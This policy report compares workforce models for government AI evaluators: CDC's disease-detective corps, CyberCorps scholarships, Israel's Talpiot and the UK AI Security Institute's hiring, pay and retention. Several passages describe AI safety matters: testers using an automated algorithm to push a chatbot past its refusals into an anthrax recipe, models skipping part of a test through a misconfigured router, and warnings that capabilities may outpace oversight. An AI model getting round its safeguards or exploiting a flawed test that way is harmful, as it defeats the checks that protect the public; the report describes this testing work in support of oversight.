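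*Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* estimates that about 80% of recent graduates, and close to 100% in many countries, still work for their national health ministry or its equivalent. Some governments created posts for graduates, such as provincial epidemiologist, or required the training for existing jobs. Graduates also supervise later trainees, which gradually eases the shortage of teachers.

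The studies behind such figures often measure different things. Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010), in *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, reviewed alumni records and counted graduates as retained if they stayed and worked in their home countries. This measures emigration better than it measures government service. *Strengthening national, regional and global health capacity through the WHO Western Pacific* reports a survey of 53 people who had completed a further World Health Organization fellowship in the region. Of these, 87% were in the country where they had first trained, but only 72% worked for a national or local health department. The fellows were a select group who had already completed one programme.

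*A scoping review on how field epidemiology training programs are addressing regional and global health priorities* later found that the proportion of graduates in particular roles was still unclear. Foreign programs modeled on the American one show that the method works outside the United States, at least well enough for ministries to keep using it, but not that it would keep people in government if private employers offered several times the pay.

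### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The EIS had already shrunk before the Trump administration's cuts. The classes of 2022 and 2023 had 86 officers each, and the class of 2024 had 49, according to CDC (2024). The next two classes had 47 and 40.

In February 2025, CDC's leaders warned first-year EIS officers that they would lose their jobs in a mass dismissal of probationary employees, mostly recent hires with little legal protection. CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies* reports that the officers did not get termination letters that weekend. Others did, including people who had recently finished CDC fellowships and taken permanent jobs there. KFF Health News' *CDC Firings Undermine Public Health Work Far Beyond Washington* reports that trainees in other CDC programmes also lost their jobs.

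A hiring freeze then threatened the class of 2025. New officers matched with their postings before the health department had approved hiring them, and the department exempted them only weeks before their planned start on 30 June, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*. Some officials partly blamed a mix-up within CDC for the delay.

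That October, during a government shutdown, officials sent layoff notices to more than 1,000 CDC employees. About 70 of them were EIS officers, according to anonymous accounts gathered by CIDRAP, a disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The government soon reversed the officers' notices, and an official quoted by Fortune (2025) blamed a technical error. A former CDC leader told Newsday that the notices went out by administrative unit, usually to everyone in it. Keeping a whole corps in one unit makes it easier to manage, but also makes it easier to lay off the whole corps by mistake.

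These threats may have discouraged applicants. CDC received 274 applications for the class of 2026, down 19% from the year before. If CDC kept to its usual calendar, people applied in the months after the February warning. CDC has also stopped processing applications from foreigners without permanent residence, which could explain some of the decline.

Losing potential supervisors could do more lasting damage. A union-backed analysis in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* estimates that CDC lost 3,810 of its 12,705 working employees between March 2025 and May 2026. Only 21 officers in the class of 2025 went to CDC's own centres, down from 32 in the class before. A centre that has lost experienced staff can host fewer trainees, though some officers may have preferred state postings.

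CDC's staffing recovered more slowly than its funding. Congress largely returned the agency's funding to earlier levels in January 2026, according to NPR's *A leadership vacuum adds to strains on the CDC* (2026). CDC made only 95 new hires between January and July, by the union's count in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). Heckman's *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (2026) reported that CDC leaders were still finishing a hiring plan in late October.

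### What an AI institute could borrow

An AI institute could copy much of the method. It could recruit people who already know machine learning, cybersecurity or laboratory biology, teach them for a month, and then have each work on live evaluations beside an experienced evaluator. It might require every trainee to help run a test, publish a result and explain it to officials. The EIS requirement to evaluate a surveillance system would also suit an AI institute. Trainees could audit an existing test for faults, such as the misconfigured router that let models skip part of AISI's Zero Energy range.

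The first constraint would be finding enough supervisors. An institute that took 20 trainees a year for two years would need 40 primary supervisors under CDC's rules, more than AISI's entire technical team in early 2024. Langmuir faced a similar shortage and started with a class of 23, and his graduates later supervised others. But an officer who learned to interview patients in 2021 can still teach that skill, whereas advice on getting the best performance out of a 2021 model would be of little use now.

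AI trainees would also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. Petras and her colleagues knew they had the right source once the laboratory had found the bacterium in the spray. But when a model scores poorly, an evaluator often can't tell whether the model is weak or the test was badly run, so trainees would depend even more on a good supervisor's judgement.

Doctors' willingness to join the EIS suggests that able people will accept much lower pay for two years if the work is interesting and helps their careers. But frontier developers often pay experienced engineers several times an EIS officer's salary. AI evaluators also have few government employers to choose from, whereas public health graduates can look for work in every state. Many evaluators would probably leave for the companies whose systems they had tested. The government would lose less than France does when a young engineer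 leaves, because each trainee would already have worked for it for two years.

Alumni could still help in an emergency, as some proposals for an AI reserve suggest. In March 2020 Cynthia Ogden, a former EIS officer, asked fellow alumni in health departments where CDC could send its idle mobile laboratories to test people for COVID-19. An AI institute's alumni might similarly know whom to call after a serious incident. Alumni working for developers, though, would need their employers' permission and could not credibly investigate their own company's model. The institute would have to settle the terms of their help before an emergency.

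## Education repaid in service: CyberCorps and Talpiot

Unlike EIS officers, students on a scholarship repaid in service do little work for the state until they graduate, and a job has to be ready for them by then. CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, an American civilian programme, pays for degrees in cybersecurity on these terms, and Talpiot, an Israeli military programme, pays for degrees in mathematics and physics. Of the two, only Talpiot's managers control the jobs their graduates go into, and in 2025 many CyberCorps graduates found that the government had stopped hiring.

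### What CyberCorps pays and what students owe

CyberCorps grew out of a 1998 presidential directive on protecting the country's computer systems. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds university research, runs it with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, and the Department of Homeland Security. The first 31 students started in autumn 2001. By October 2025 the total had reached 6,146, according to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026).

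NSF gives grants to universities, 106 of them in January 2026, and each university chooses students through its own competition. The winners get up to three years of tuition and a stipend, which Oregon State University's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service* puts at $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students. Georgetown University's *Application Information* also lists health insurance and $6,000 a year for expenses. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022) reports total awards of about $621 million to 4,707 recipients, or roughly $132,000 each.

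In return, graduates work in a government cybersecurity job for as long as the scholarship lasted. They have 18 months after graduation to start and five years to finish. The law sets a target of placing at least 70% of graduates in federal executive agencies. No more than 20% may go to Congress or to state, local and tribal bodies, and no more than 10% may teach at participating universities. GAO found that 64% had gone to executive agencies up to October 2021, and another 24% to national laboratories and similar research centres.

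Graduates who do not serve must repay their award. Their university calculates the amount, allowing for any service already done, and whatever they fail to repay becomes a federal student loan, with interest from the date of the original award (NSF, 2023). NSF can waive the debt if service is impossible or repayment would cause extreme hardship, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal statutes. NSF has rarely done so, and its breakdown for 2018 to 2025 lists 18 full or partial releases and three pending requests.

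Early service agreements released graduates from any obligation if the government had not made a federal job available. NSF's records show that 38 of the 357 graduates from the first three intakes were released, perhaps for this reason. The current terms treat students who cannot find a government job much like those who refuse to look for one.

### How graduates find posts, and how long they stay

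CyberCorps participants find their own jobs. They have to do an internship, usually at a federal agency, and attend a January job fair in Washington where agencies recruit. Agencies can hire them without the usual open competition and later make them permanent. GAO found that some agencies did not make full use of this power. It also found that a top-secret clearance could take up to two years, longer than the 18 months a graduate has to start work. Permanent residents can also win scholarships, but most agencies hire only citizens.

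Still, 82% of the graduates who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025 did so within about six months of graduating. The National Security Agency had hired 846 graduates since the programme began, and the Navy 443. Average pay for the 2020 to 2025 graduates was about $85,000.

NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3%, or 4,724 of 4,959 graduates. That excludes 410 graduates who were still looking for a job within their 18 months. Counting them would lower the rate to 88%. This is probably too low as a forecast, because some had only just graduated, but 410 is about as many students as the programme usually enrols in a year. The figures are also rough, since NSF's yearly placements add up to only 4,056 and it does not explain the difference.

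Much less is known about how long graduates stay in government. OPM is supposed to follow them for up to eight years after their service ends, and does so by survey. Between 2014 and 2019 only 32% to 50% of them replied, which GAO judged too few to calculate retention. Graduates in the intelligence agencies, the programme's biggest employers, are especially hard to track.

In a 2025 survey of 440 people who had completed their CyberCorps service one to eight years earlier, about half (227) had stayed in their first job for at least three years. This is a poor measure of retention because someone promoted into a different post at the same agency counts as having left. People who moved to industry may also have been less likely to answer. After 25 years, the US government still does not know whether CyberCorps provides long-serving specialists or mostly people who leave after their two or three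 years of service.

### The graduates of 2025 and 2026

Even before the federal hiring freeze, CyberCorps students outnumbered agency representatives at the program's job fair by a growing margin. In January 2025, 946 students met 338 representatives, compared with 835 and 426 a year earlier. Later that month the new Trump administration froze most federal hiring. The freeze disrupted CyberCorps' route into government jobs and left many of its students burdened by debt, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025).

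CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that one student had lost a job offer that spring and another an internship. The scholarships that students might have to repay often ran to six figures. In July, an official email advised them to "Get creative in your search!" At a September fair, some agencies had no vacancies, and most of the jobs at the others did not count towards the service obligation. Organisers had cancelled the next January fair and promised one in October instead, but it never took place.

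One organiser said more than 200 students had organised to look for a way out. The students CyberScoop interviewed may have been among the unluckiest or angriest, so their accounts cannot show how common each problem was. But NSF counted 410 graduates still looking for jobs on 1 October 2025, so the shortage of jobs probably affected many more people than those interviewed.

The students had few good alternatives. OPM pointed them to state and local government, but they found those jobs just as scarce. A PhD would only postpone the obligation. Joining the armed forces could satisfy it, though none of those interviewed wanted to. A job in industry might pay enough to clear the debt, but competition was fierce. One student also felt guilty about breaking a promise to the government, even though it had no job to offer.

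During a government shutdown in autumn 2025, OPM promised a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time, CyberScoop reported. Without a deferment, someone who graduated in May 2025 has until November 2026 to start a qualifying job. A deferment helps only if agencies start hiring again before it runs out. OPM also told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that no scholars had yet been moved into repayment. It presumably meant people caught by the freeze, because NSF's records show 170 graduates from earlier years already repaying, along with 123 people who never finished their degrees.

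Later students had similar trouble. NSF paused new enrolment in autumn 2025 and resumed it in January 2026. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, announced 100 internships for CyberCorps students, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). The internships were to start in May 2026 and last at least 12 weeks, but CISA cancelled them in April because of funding problems at Homeland Security. This was the second year running of disrupted placements for some applicants, according to CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site.

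In NSF's latest evaluation, 72% of supervisors rated CyberCorps graduates above other employees in similar jobs, so poor training does not explain the students' trouble finding jobs. The weakness was in how the government had divided the work. NSF pays for the degrees, universities choose the students, OPM checks that they serve, and each agency decides whether to hire. NSF has employed fewer than 20 of the graduates. When the agencies stopped hiring, those who had made promises to the students had no jobs to give them, and the students carried the whole financial risk.

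GAO had warned in 2022 that NSF had no strategy for managing risks to the programme. NSF has since adopted one, but a strategy could not create vacancies. The students' proposals would have helped more. These were to cancel the debts of people who could not find a post, or to offer a scholarship only when there was a job to go with it. Cancelling debts seems easier, since the government used to do it and would lose money only when it failed to provide work. But agencies would still have had to reserve posts to get the staff they had paid to train.

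The damage could outlast the freeze. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide whose boss had championed CyberCorps, told CyberScoop that he did not know how the programme could win back students' trust. Future applicants can now see that the government may withdraw the job and still hold them to the debt, and those with the best offers from industry have the least reason to take that risk.

### The extension to AI

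While these graduates were looking for work, NSF widened the programme to cover artificial intelligence and renamed it CyberAICorps. It made the first awards under the new name to 14 universities in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*. Graduates will owe service in AI or cybersecurity for at least as long as they held the scholarship.

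NSF expects students to learn to use AI for tasks such as detecting intruders and to build AI systems that can withstand attack. It had already funded courses on making AI robust to manipulation and on AI alignment, the effort to make systems act as their makers intend. This is useful preparation for parts of an evaluator's job, especially designing cyber tests and keeping them secure. But few of the students are likely to graduate before 2028, and a university course cannot easily offer daily work with unreleased models. The awards also don't change the hiring arrangements, so these students could face another hiring freeze.

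### Talpiot

Two professors proposed what became Talpiot after the 1973 Yom Kippur War, whose opening days had gone badly for Israel. The Tower, a magazine on Israeli affairs, explains that the country had also lost France as its main arms supplier. The professors wanted scientifically trained officers who could give the army a technical advantage. The programme began in 1979 under the defence ministry.

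Talpiot admits 50 students a year who have exceptional ability in mathematics and science and also show leadership, according to the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Nurturing Future Generations*. *The IDF incubator for Israel’s future CEOs*, an admiring ISRAEL21c article, says the programme takes no more than 60 of about 10,000 top scorers, or at most about 0.6%.

Talpiot recruits enlist at about 18 and study at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The course lasts three years and three months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stars of Israel*, and leads to a degree in physics and mathematics. During the course, they also train with units such as the paratroopers, air force, navy and intelligence, which is meant to teach them what soldiers need before they are asked to invent it. According to Beliefnet, students who fall behind have to leave the programme. Those who finish become lieutenants.

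They then serve for about six more years, for a total of at least nine according to Beliefnet, or ten according to The Tower. According to Palladium's *The U.S. Can Learn From Israel’s Cognitive Meritocracy*, the programme's officers write research and development job descriptions based on each service's most urgent needs, and work on matching students to jobs throughout the degree. Graduates therefore have a post waiting, and their employers have had years to plan for them. CyberCorps students get nothing similar unless an internship leads to an offer.

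Many Talpiot graduates work on military technology or in intelligence. Some choose combat instead, and The Tower mentions graduates who have commanded naval vessels and flown F-16s. Graduates finish their service at around 27 or 28, young enough to start a second career. Many have founded or run technology companies, and others work in medical devices. Nobody appears to have published a count of where whole classes ended up, so it is hard to tell from the famous founders what a typical graduate does after service.

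The ministry reports that, as of 2013, about 10% of Talpiot's 850 graduates had received one of Israel's leading security awards. That share is impressive, but the programme is small, averaging fewer than 30 graduates a year over about three decades. Early classes may have been smaller than today's, and some recruits will have dropped out.

### What conscription and prestige add

Talpiot requires a much longer commitment than CyberCorps, yet it attracts enough applicants to reject nearly all of them. Conscription explains part of this. The Tower gives the normal term of service as three years for men and two for women, so young Israelis generally owe the army some years anyway, while an American who turns down CyberCorps can go straight to work at a company. Talpiot lets its recruits spend those years getting a degree, then requires about six more.

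Conscription also helps the IDF, Israel's armed forces, find people. The IDF can assess a large share of each age group at call-up and uses the results to fill other technical posts. A separate scheme that lets graduates serve in their own professions requires very good scores and adds only 24 months to the compulsory term. An American university can choose only from students who have heard of CyberCorps and applied. Some of the students CyberScoop interviewed had not considered government work before and mainly wanted help paying for their degrees.

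Prestige is harder to measure. Talpiot is widely known to be hard to get into, so employers value the name long after a graduate leaves the army. Members of the Corps des Mines also accept early service partly because of what comes after it. CyberCorps has a hall of fame and satisfied supervisors, but it takes hundreds of students a year through about a hundred separate competitions. That spreads opportunity more widely and makes its name less likely to be as prestigious. A new AI corps could copy Talpiot's small intake and hard entrance tests, but its name would not mean much until its first graduates had done well.

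A government without conscription could still copy the reserved posts. An AI institute could decide how many evaluators it will need in three years, fund only that many students, and give each one a supervisor and a provisional job from the start. Its budget would have to survive a change of government, which CyberCorps shows is difficult. The proposed American digital academy would face the same problem.

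### Training or selection?

The achievements of Talpiot's graduates don't prove that the training works, though the programme's admirers often treat them as proof. Talpiot takes some of Israel's most able 18-year-olds, and many of them would have done well anyway. Statisticians call this a selection effect, which arises when the people in a programme differ from those outside it in ways that also affect their later success.

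Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of Talpiot graduates win a security award, compared with 1% of other officers in military research, a gap of nine percentage points. If 7% of the Talpiot recruits would have won an award after an ordinary degree and research post, the programme accounts for only three points of the gap. The ability of the people it selected accounts for the other six. Nobody knows what share of actual recruits would have won an award without the programme, so the ministry's figure cannot show how much the programme adds.

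The training is also only part of what the programme provides. Its graduates get important research jobs early, and an officer on an important project has more chances to win an award than one who maintains radios. The Talpiot name and contacts may also help them later in business. If the jobs matter most, another country could copy the degree exactly and still not get the same results. Expelling students who fall behind also raises the average, because figures for graduates leave out those for whom the training did not work.

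CyberCorps has a milder version of this problem. Supervisors' high opinion of its graduates could reflect either the teaching or universities' skill in picking good students. In the same evaluation, 14% of graduates who had just completed their service had needed remedial training at work. That is some evidence about the teaching, but it is hard to tell whether 14% is high without a figure for other new employees.

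A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so any later difference between them would mostly come from the programme. The test would be slow because Talpiot is so small. If researchers took the ten people nearest the cut-off on each side every year, they would need thirty years to get 300 in each group. Even if the programme doubled its members' chance of winning an award from 5% to 10%, the difference would then be only a little over twice its standard error, which is barely enough to distinguish it from chance. The applicants who missed would probably join other technical units, so the study would compare Talpiot with the army's next best training rather than with no training.

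Selection can still be worth paying for, because a government gains something by finding a gifted 18-year-old before companies do, even if the lectures add little. But if most of the benefit comes from selection, the government might do better to spend less on a special school and more on finding people and giving them good jobs. An AI corps could learn the effect of its training sooner than Talpiot could by measuring something more common than awards, such as how well people run a standard evaluation after two years. If it had more good applicants than places, it could draw lots among those near the cut-off and pay those not chosen to take the same test.

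## The United Kingdom: hiring experts into the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hires people who already know how to test AI systems or have closely related skills, and pays them well above normal civil service rates. Many see the job as a limited period of public service. This is the strongest existing alternative to training evaluators from the start in a corps, so anyone who proposes a corps has to explain what it would do better.

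### From 14 researchers to about 200 staff

In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). That June he launched the Frontier AI Taskforce to build a research team inside government. Some months later it had 14 researchers, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. In November Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute.

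The technical team had more than 30 people by early 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 100, out of a total staff of about 200, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a new head. The other hundred or so work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. In May 2026 the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, but it probably counted only the technical staff.

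A corps could not have grown this quickly. If Britain had enrolled students in autumn 2023 on a course as long as Talpiot's (three years and three months), they would have graduated around the start of 2027, after AISI had tested several generations of models.

Published figures for AISI's budget differ because they cover different periods. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, gives an annual budget of about £66 million and also reports that the government provided £240 million in 2025. The larger sum would last about three and a half years at that rate, so it is probably meant to cover several years. In May 2026, The New York Times reported £360 million of government backing, which looks like the total since the institute began. Even £66 million a year is far more than the roughly $10 million a year that the American testing centre receives.

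In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the Budget confirmed it four days later. This and the £240 million also add up to £360 million, but the match is a coincidence, because the New York Times article appeared five months before the announcement. The government does not seem to have specified how long the new money has to last. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%, and over two years by about 90%.

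The same Budget will make it harder for AISI to recruit. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. Both will compete with AISI for some of the same people. If a government funds several new technical bodies at once but trains nobody to staff them, they may mostly hire from one another.

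AISI has also changed departments. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up its previous department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its page on the government website now lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. AISI kept publishing test results that autumn, so the disruption does not appear to have stopped its work.

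### Hiring without open competition

The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, in which anyone eligible may apply and the best candidate gets the job. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule but can exempt an appointment under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the civil service justify it.

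AISI asked for help with recruitment in 2024. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the experts AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the institute had to be set up fast and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people to certain types of role without open competition, provided that it put them through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on how it used the exemption.

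The Commission monitored the results, found AISI's reports satisfactory and raised the number of people the department could appoint this way. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, at Pay Band 2 and above, so outsiders can check at least some of them. Without these safeguards, a minister could use such an exemption to give jobs to friends. The published account comes from the regulator that designed the scheme, and it does not give the number of appointments or compare these recruits with people hired through open competition.

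According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. AISI is therefore judging what applicants can already do. The Corps des Mines has a harder task, because it has to guess from the examination ranks of people aged about 23 who will make a good senior official at 45.

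Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, thinks some standard civil service methods make it harder to spot people with unusual technical skills. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he cites hiding applicants' names and using the same panel assessment for everyone. Both methods exist to reduce bias, and favouritism comes easily in a small field where people already know one another's work. AISI's interviews and coding tests reduce this risk but do not remove it.

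AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors visas, though its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Xander Davies, the head of the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who turned down the technology industry in San Francisco after Harvard. A career corps limited to citizens could not have recruited him.

Security vetting restricts foreign recruits more than immigration law does. Not every AISI job needs a clearance, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. An engineer who moved from California for a two-year tour would become eligible for the middle level, Security Clearance, around the time the tour ended. Wallich says the process can stop experts from sharing what they know in classified discussions.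 This matters because AISI works closely with the intelligence agencies, which may hold the best evidence about who would misuse a model.

A corps that recruited students already living in Britain would have an advantage here, because the state could vet them while they trained and they could start work with their clearances. The government would have to start vetting early, since American CyberCorps graduates have sometimes waited up to two years for a top-secret clearance.

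### What the experts earn

AISI pays technical staff a base salary, which follows civil service grades, and a technical allowance, which brings the total closer to market pay. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for engineers interested in controlling AI agents, gives the pay scale in use in summer 2026. The last column of the table applies the employer's pension contribution rate of 28.97% to the base salary.

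| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

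At the top level the allowance makes up almost half of the pay, but the government makes no pension contribution on it. If the government contributed 28.97% of the full £145,000, the contribution would be about £42,000, roughly £20,400 more than it is. Going by the advertisement for AISI's director, a director who earned £100,000, all of it salary, would get a pension contribution of £28,970, more than a technical expert gets on £145,000.

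Many AISI recruits may not mind the split. A civil service pension pays a retirement income based on salary and years of service, so it appeals most to people who plan a long career in government. Someone who intends to stay for two years will care more about this year's salary. But the split weakens one of the few advantages government has over a technology company, and it does so for the people AISI would most like to keep.

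AISI pays well for a government body, but modestly compared with the AI industry. Many of its staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times. The institute has some room to raise pay, but not enough to match such offers. If all 100 technical staff earned £145,000, their pay and pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year before payroll taxes, or a quarter of its £66 million annual budget. Paying each of them $1 million would cost roughly £74 million, more than the whole budget.

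Some recruits give up more than salary. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the newspaper. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was heading for $900 billion. Hogarth may well have given up a fortune, although his holding would have grown less than the company's valuation because new investors dilute existing shareholdings.

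The sale was clearly right for someone who would lead the testing of Anthropic's models, but having to sell shares is a cost of joining government that pay scales don't include. Engineers who have worked at a frontier developer often own shares in it, and they are the people most likely to have the elicitation skills that are hard to teach. A corps that recruited students would rarely face this problem at first, because few 20-year-olds own shares in an AI company. Its problem would come later, when members could leave for companies that offer them shares.

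### Who stays and who leaves

A comparison between AISI and a corps depends heavily on how long AISI's experts stay, but no one appears to have published a figure. The government's answers to Parliament cover the whole of DSIT. According to Parallel Parliament, about 100 people joined the department's payroll in the 2023–24 financial year and about 30 left. Another answer on Parallel Parliament gave 148 as the number who had left since the department's records began. Most of those people had probably never worked at AISI. The department said it had not yet developed figures on length of service.

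AISI appears to be worried about retention. In 2026 it advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to lead work on pay and retention, which the advertisement described as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer. The person hired would gather evidence on market pay and develop "non-standard" rewards. The salary was £44,620, about £20,000 less than the institute's lowest-paid technical recruits get. An organisation that wanted to grow might create this job even if few people were leaving, so the advertisement doesn't show that turnover is high.

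AISI's recruits have little obligation to stay. The Commission describes exceptions to open competition as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so the people AISI hires fastest may also be temporary. None of the institute's recruitment notices mentions a duty to repay anything. Even the new director only has to agree to an "expected" stay of three years, which is not binding according to the advertisement. By contrast, a Mines engineer who left after three years would owe the French state tens of thousands of euros.

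Several senior people have left their posts. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-creator of the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The AI Security Institute still listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist in June 2026, but by November its careers page listed him as the former chief scientist. The same page lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She would stay on as vice-chair while taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

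AISI also changed directors that summer, when Henry de Zoete took over from an interim director who had come from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It therefore replaced or lost its director, chief technology officer and chief scientist within about six months. That much turnover could hurt a small institute that depends on a few well-known researchers to attract others. But none of these departures is known to have been about pay, and founders often leave new organisations after two or three years. The careers of a few leaders are also weak evidence about the hundred engineers below them.

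Some people who leave AISI stay in the field. Wallich now manages research programmes at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that trains AI safety researchers. Antony Declercq, AISI's former head of institutional strategy, works on AI governance at the research organisation RAND Europe, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. AISI lost their labour, but governments can still draw on their knowledge, much as public health still benefits from former EIS officers. An engineer who joined a frontier developer would be a greater loss to the institute, though a developer that employs former evaluators might take outside tests more seriously.

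Wallich says that rigid promotion rules in the British civil service can frustrate staff. The pay scale may add to that frustration for AISI's engineers, since base salary stops rising at level 6 and total pay is capped at £145,000. A corps would offer more room for promotion, with senior posts elsewhere in government. But France's experience suggests that these promotions tend to lead away from technical work, and an evaluator who spends a decade pursuing them will no longer know how to test the latest model.

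### What the hired experts have achieved

The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm they had written to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until the chatbot produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

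AISI passes what it finds to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Davies said the companies were strengthening their systems with his team. It is hard to know how much safer the repaired models are, because AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a working attack would be reckless, but it means Parliament and the public have to take a good deal on trust.

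Developers have valued AISI enough to give it early access to their models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. AISI published its findings six days later, including the results on the 32-step network attack, and security experts cited them widely. A team still learning the work could hardly have done this so quickly. AISI has also awarded over £27 million in research grants to more than 60 teams around the world.

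The institute's advice reaches the prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the institute's directors, warned him about AI systems that could improve themselves without human involvement. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter's main conclusion was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors said they held this belief with great uncertainty.

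Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and gave AISI the job of publishing proposals for international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He built his public case on the institute's judgement, though he might have acted without it, since a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before. Few of the French engineers who advise ministers could expect a leader to rely so publicly on their judgement when their organisation was still so new.

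Wallich and a colleague have also spread some of AISI's knowledge more widely by developing training on frontier AI, which has reached more than 400 civil servants. A short course could help officials read evaluations critically, though it will not make them evaluators. That would still be useful, because a government needs many more people who can read test results than people who can produce them.

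These achievements make a good case for hiring experts, but AISI had advantages besides its recruitment method. It started before almost any other government body of its kind, had far more money than most, and could offer recruits direct access to the prime minister's office. Another country that copied the class approvals and the pay scale might get fewer applicants.

### What they cannot compel

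AISI only advises, and in October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give it binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described the institute's commitment to scientific research. Thirteen months later Burnham was still offering companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and asking them to be transparent.

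Its researchers also do not learn how developers train their leading models, which limits what they can conclude from a test. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, evaluators cannot tell from the refusal whether the developer removed the dangerous knowledge from the training data or only trained the model to refuse. The second case is more dangerous because someone may find a way past the refusal. Evaluators also can't rule out that a model's training data included similar test questions. More tests give some clues about both, but the developer's records would often answer both questions sooner.

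AISI's access to new models proved fragile on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

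Then the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The request came the same month the companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

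AISI kept some access. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and de Zoete maintained that it still had long-standing arrangements with the main developers. A short delay also does less harm than a refusal. But British ministers had relied on good relations with developers instead of legal rights, and those relations gave AISI little protection once the developers' own government objected. Better-trained staff would not have changed this, whether AISI had hired them or a corps had trained them. A British law might not have solved the problem either, since an American company could face conflicting demands from the two governments.

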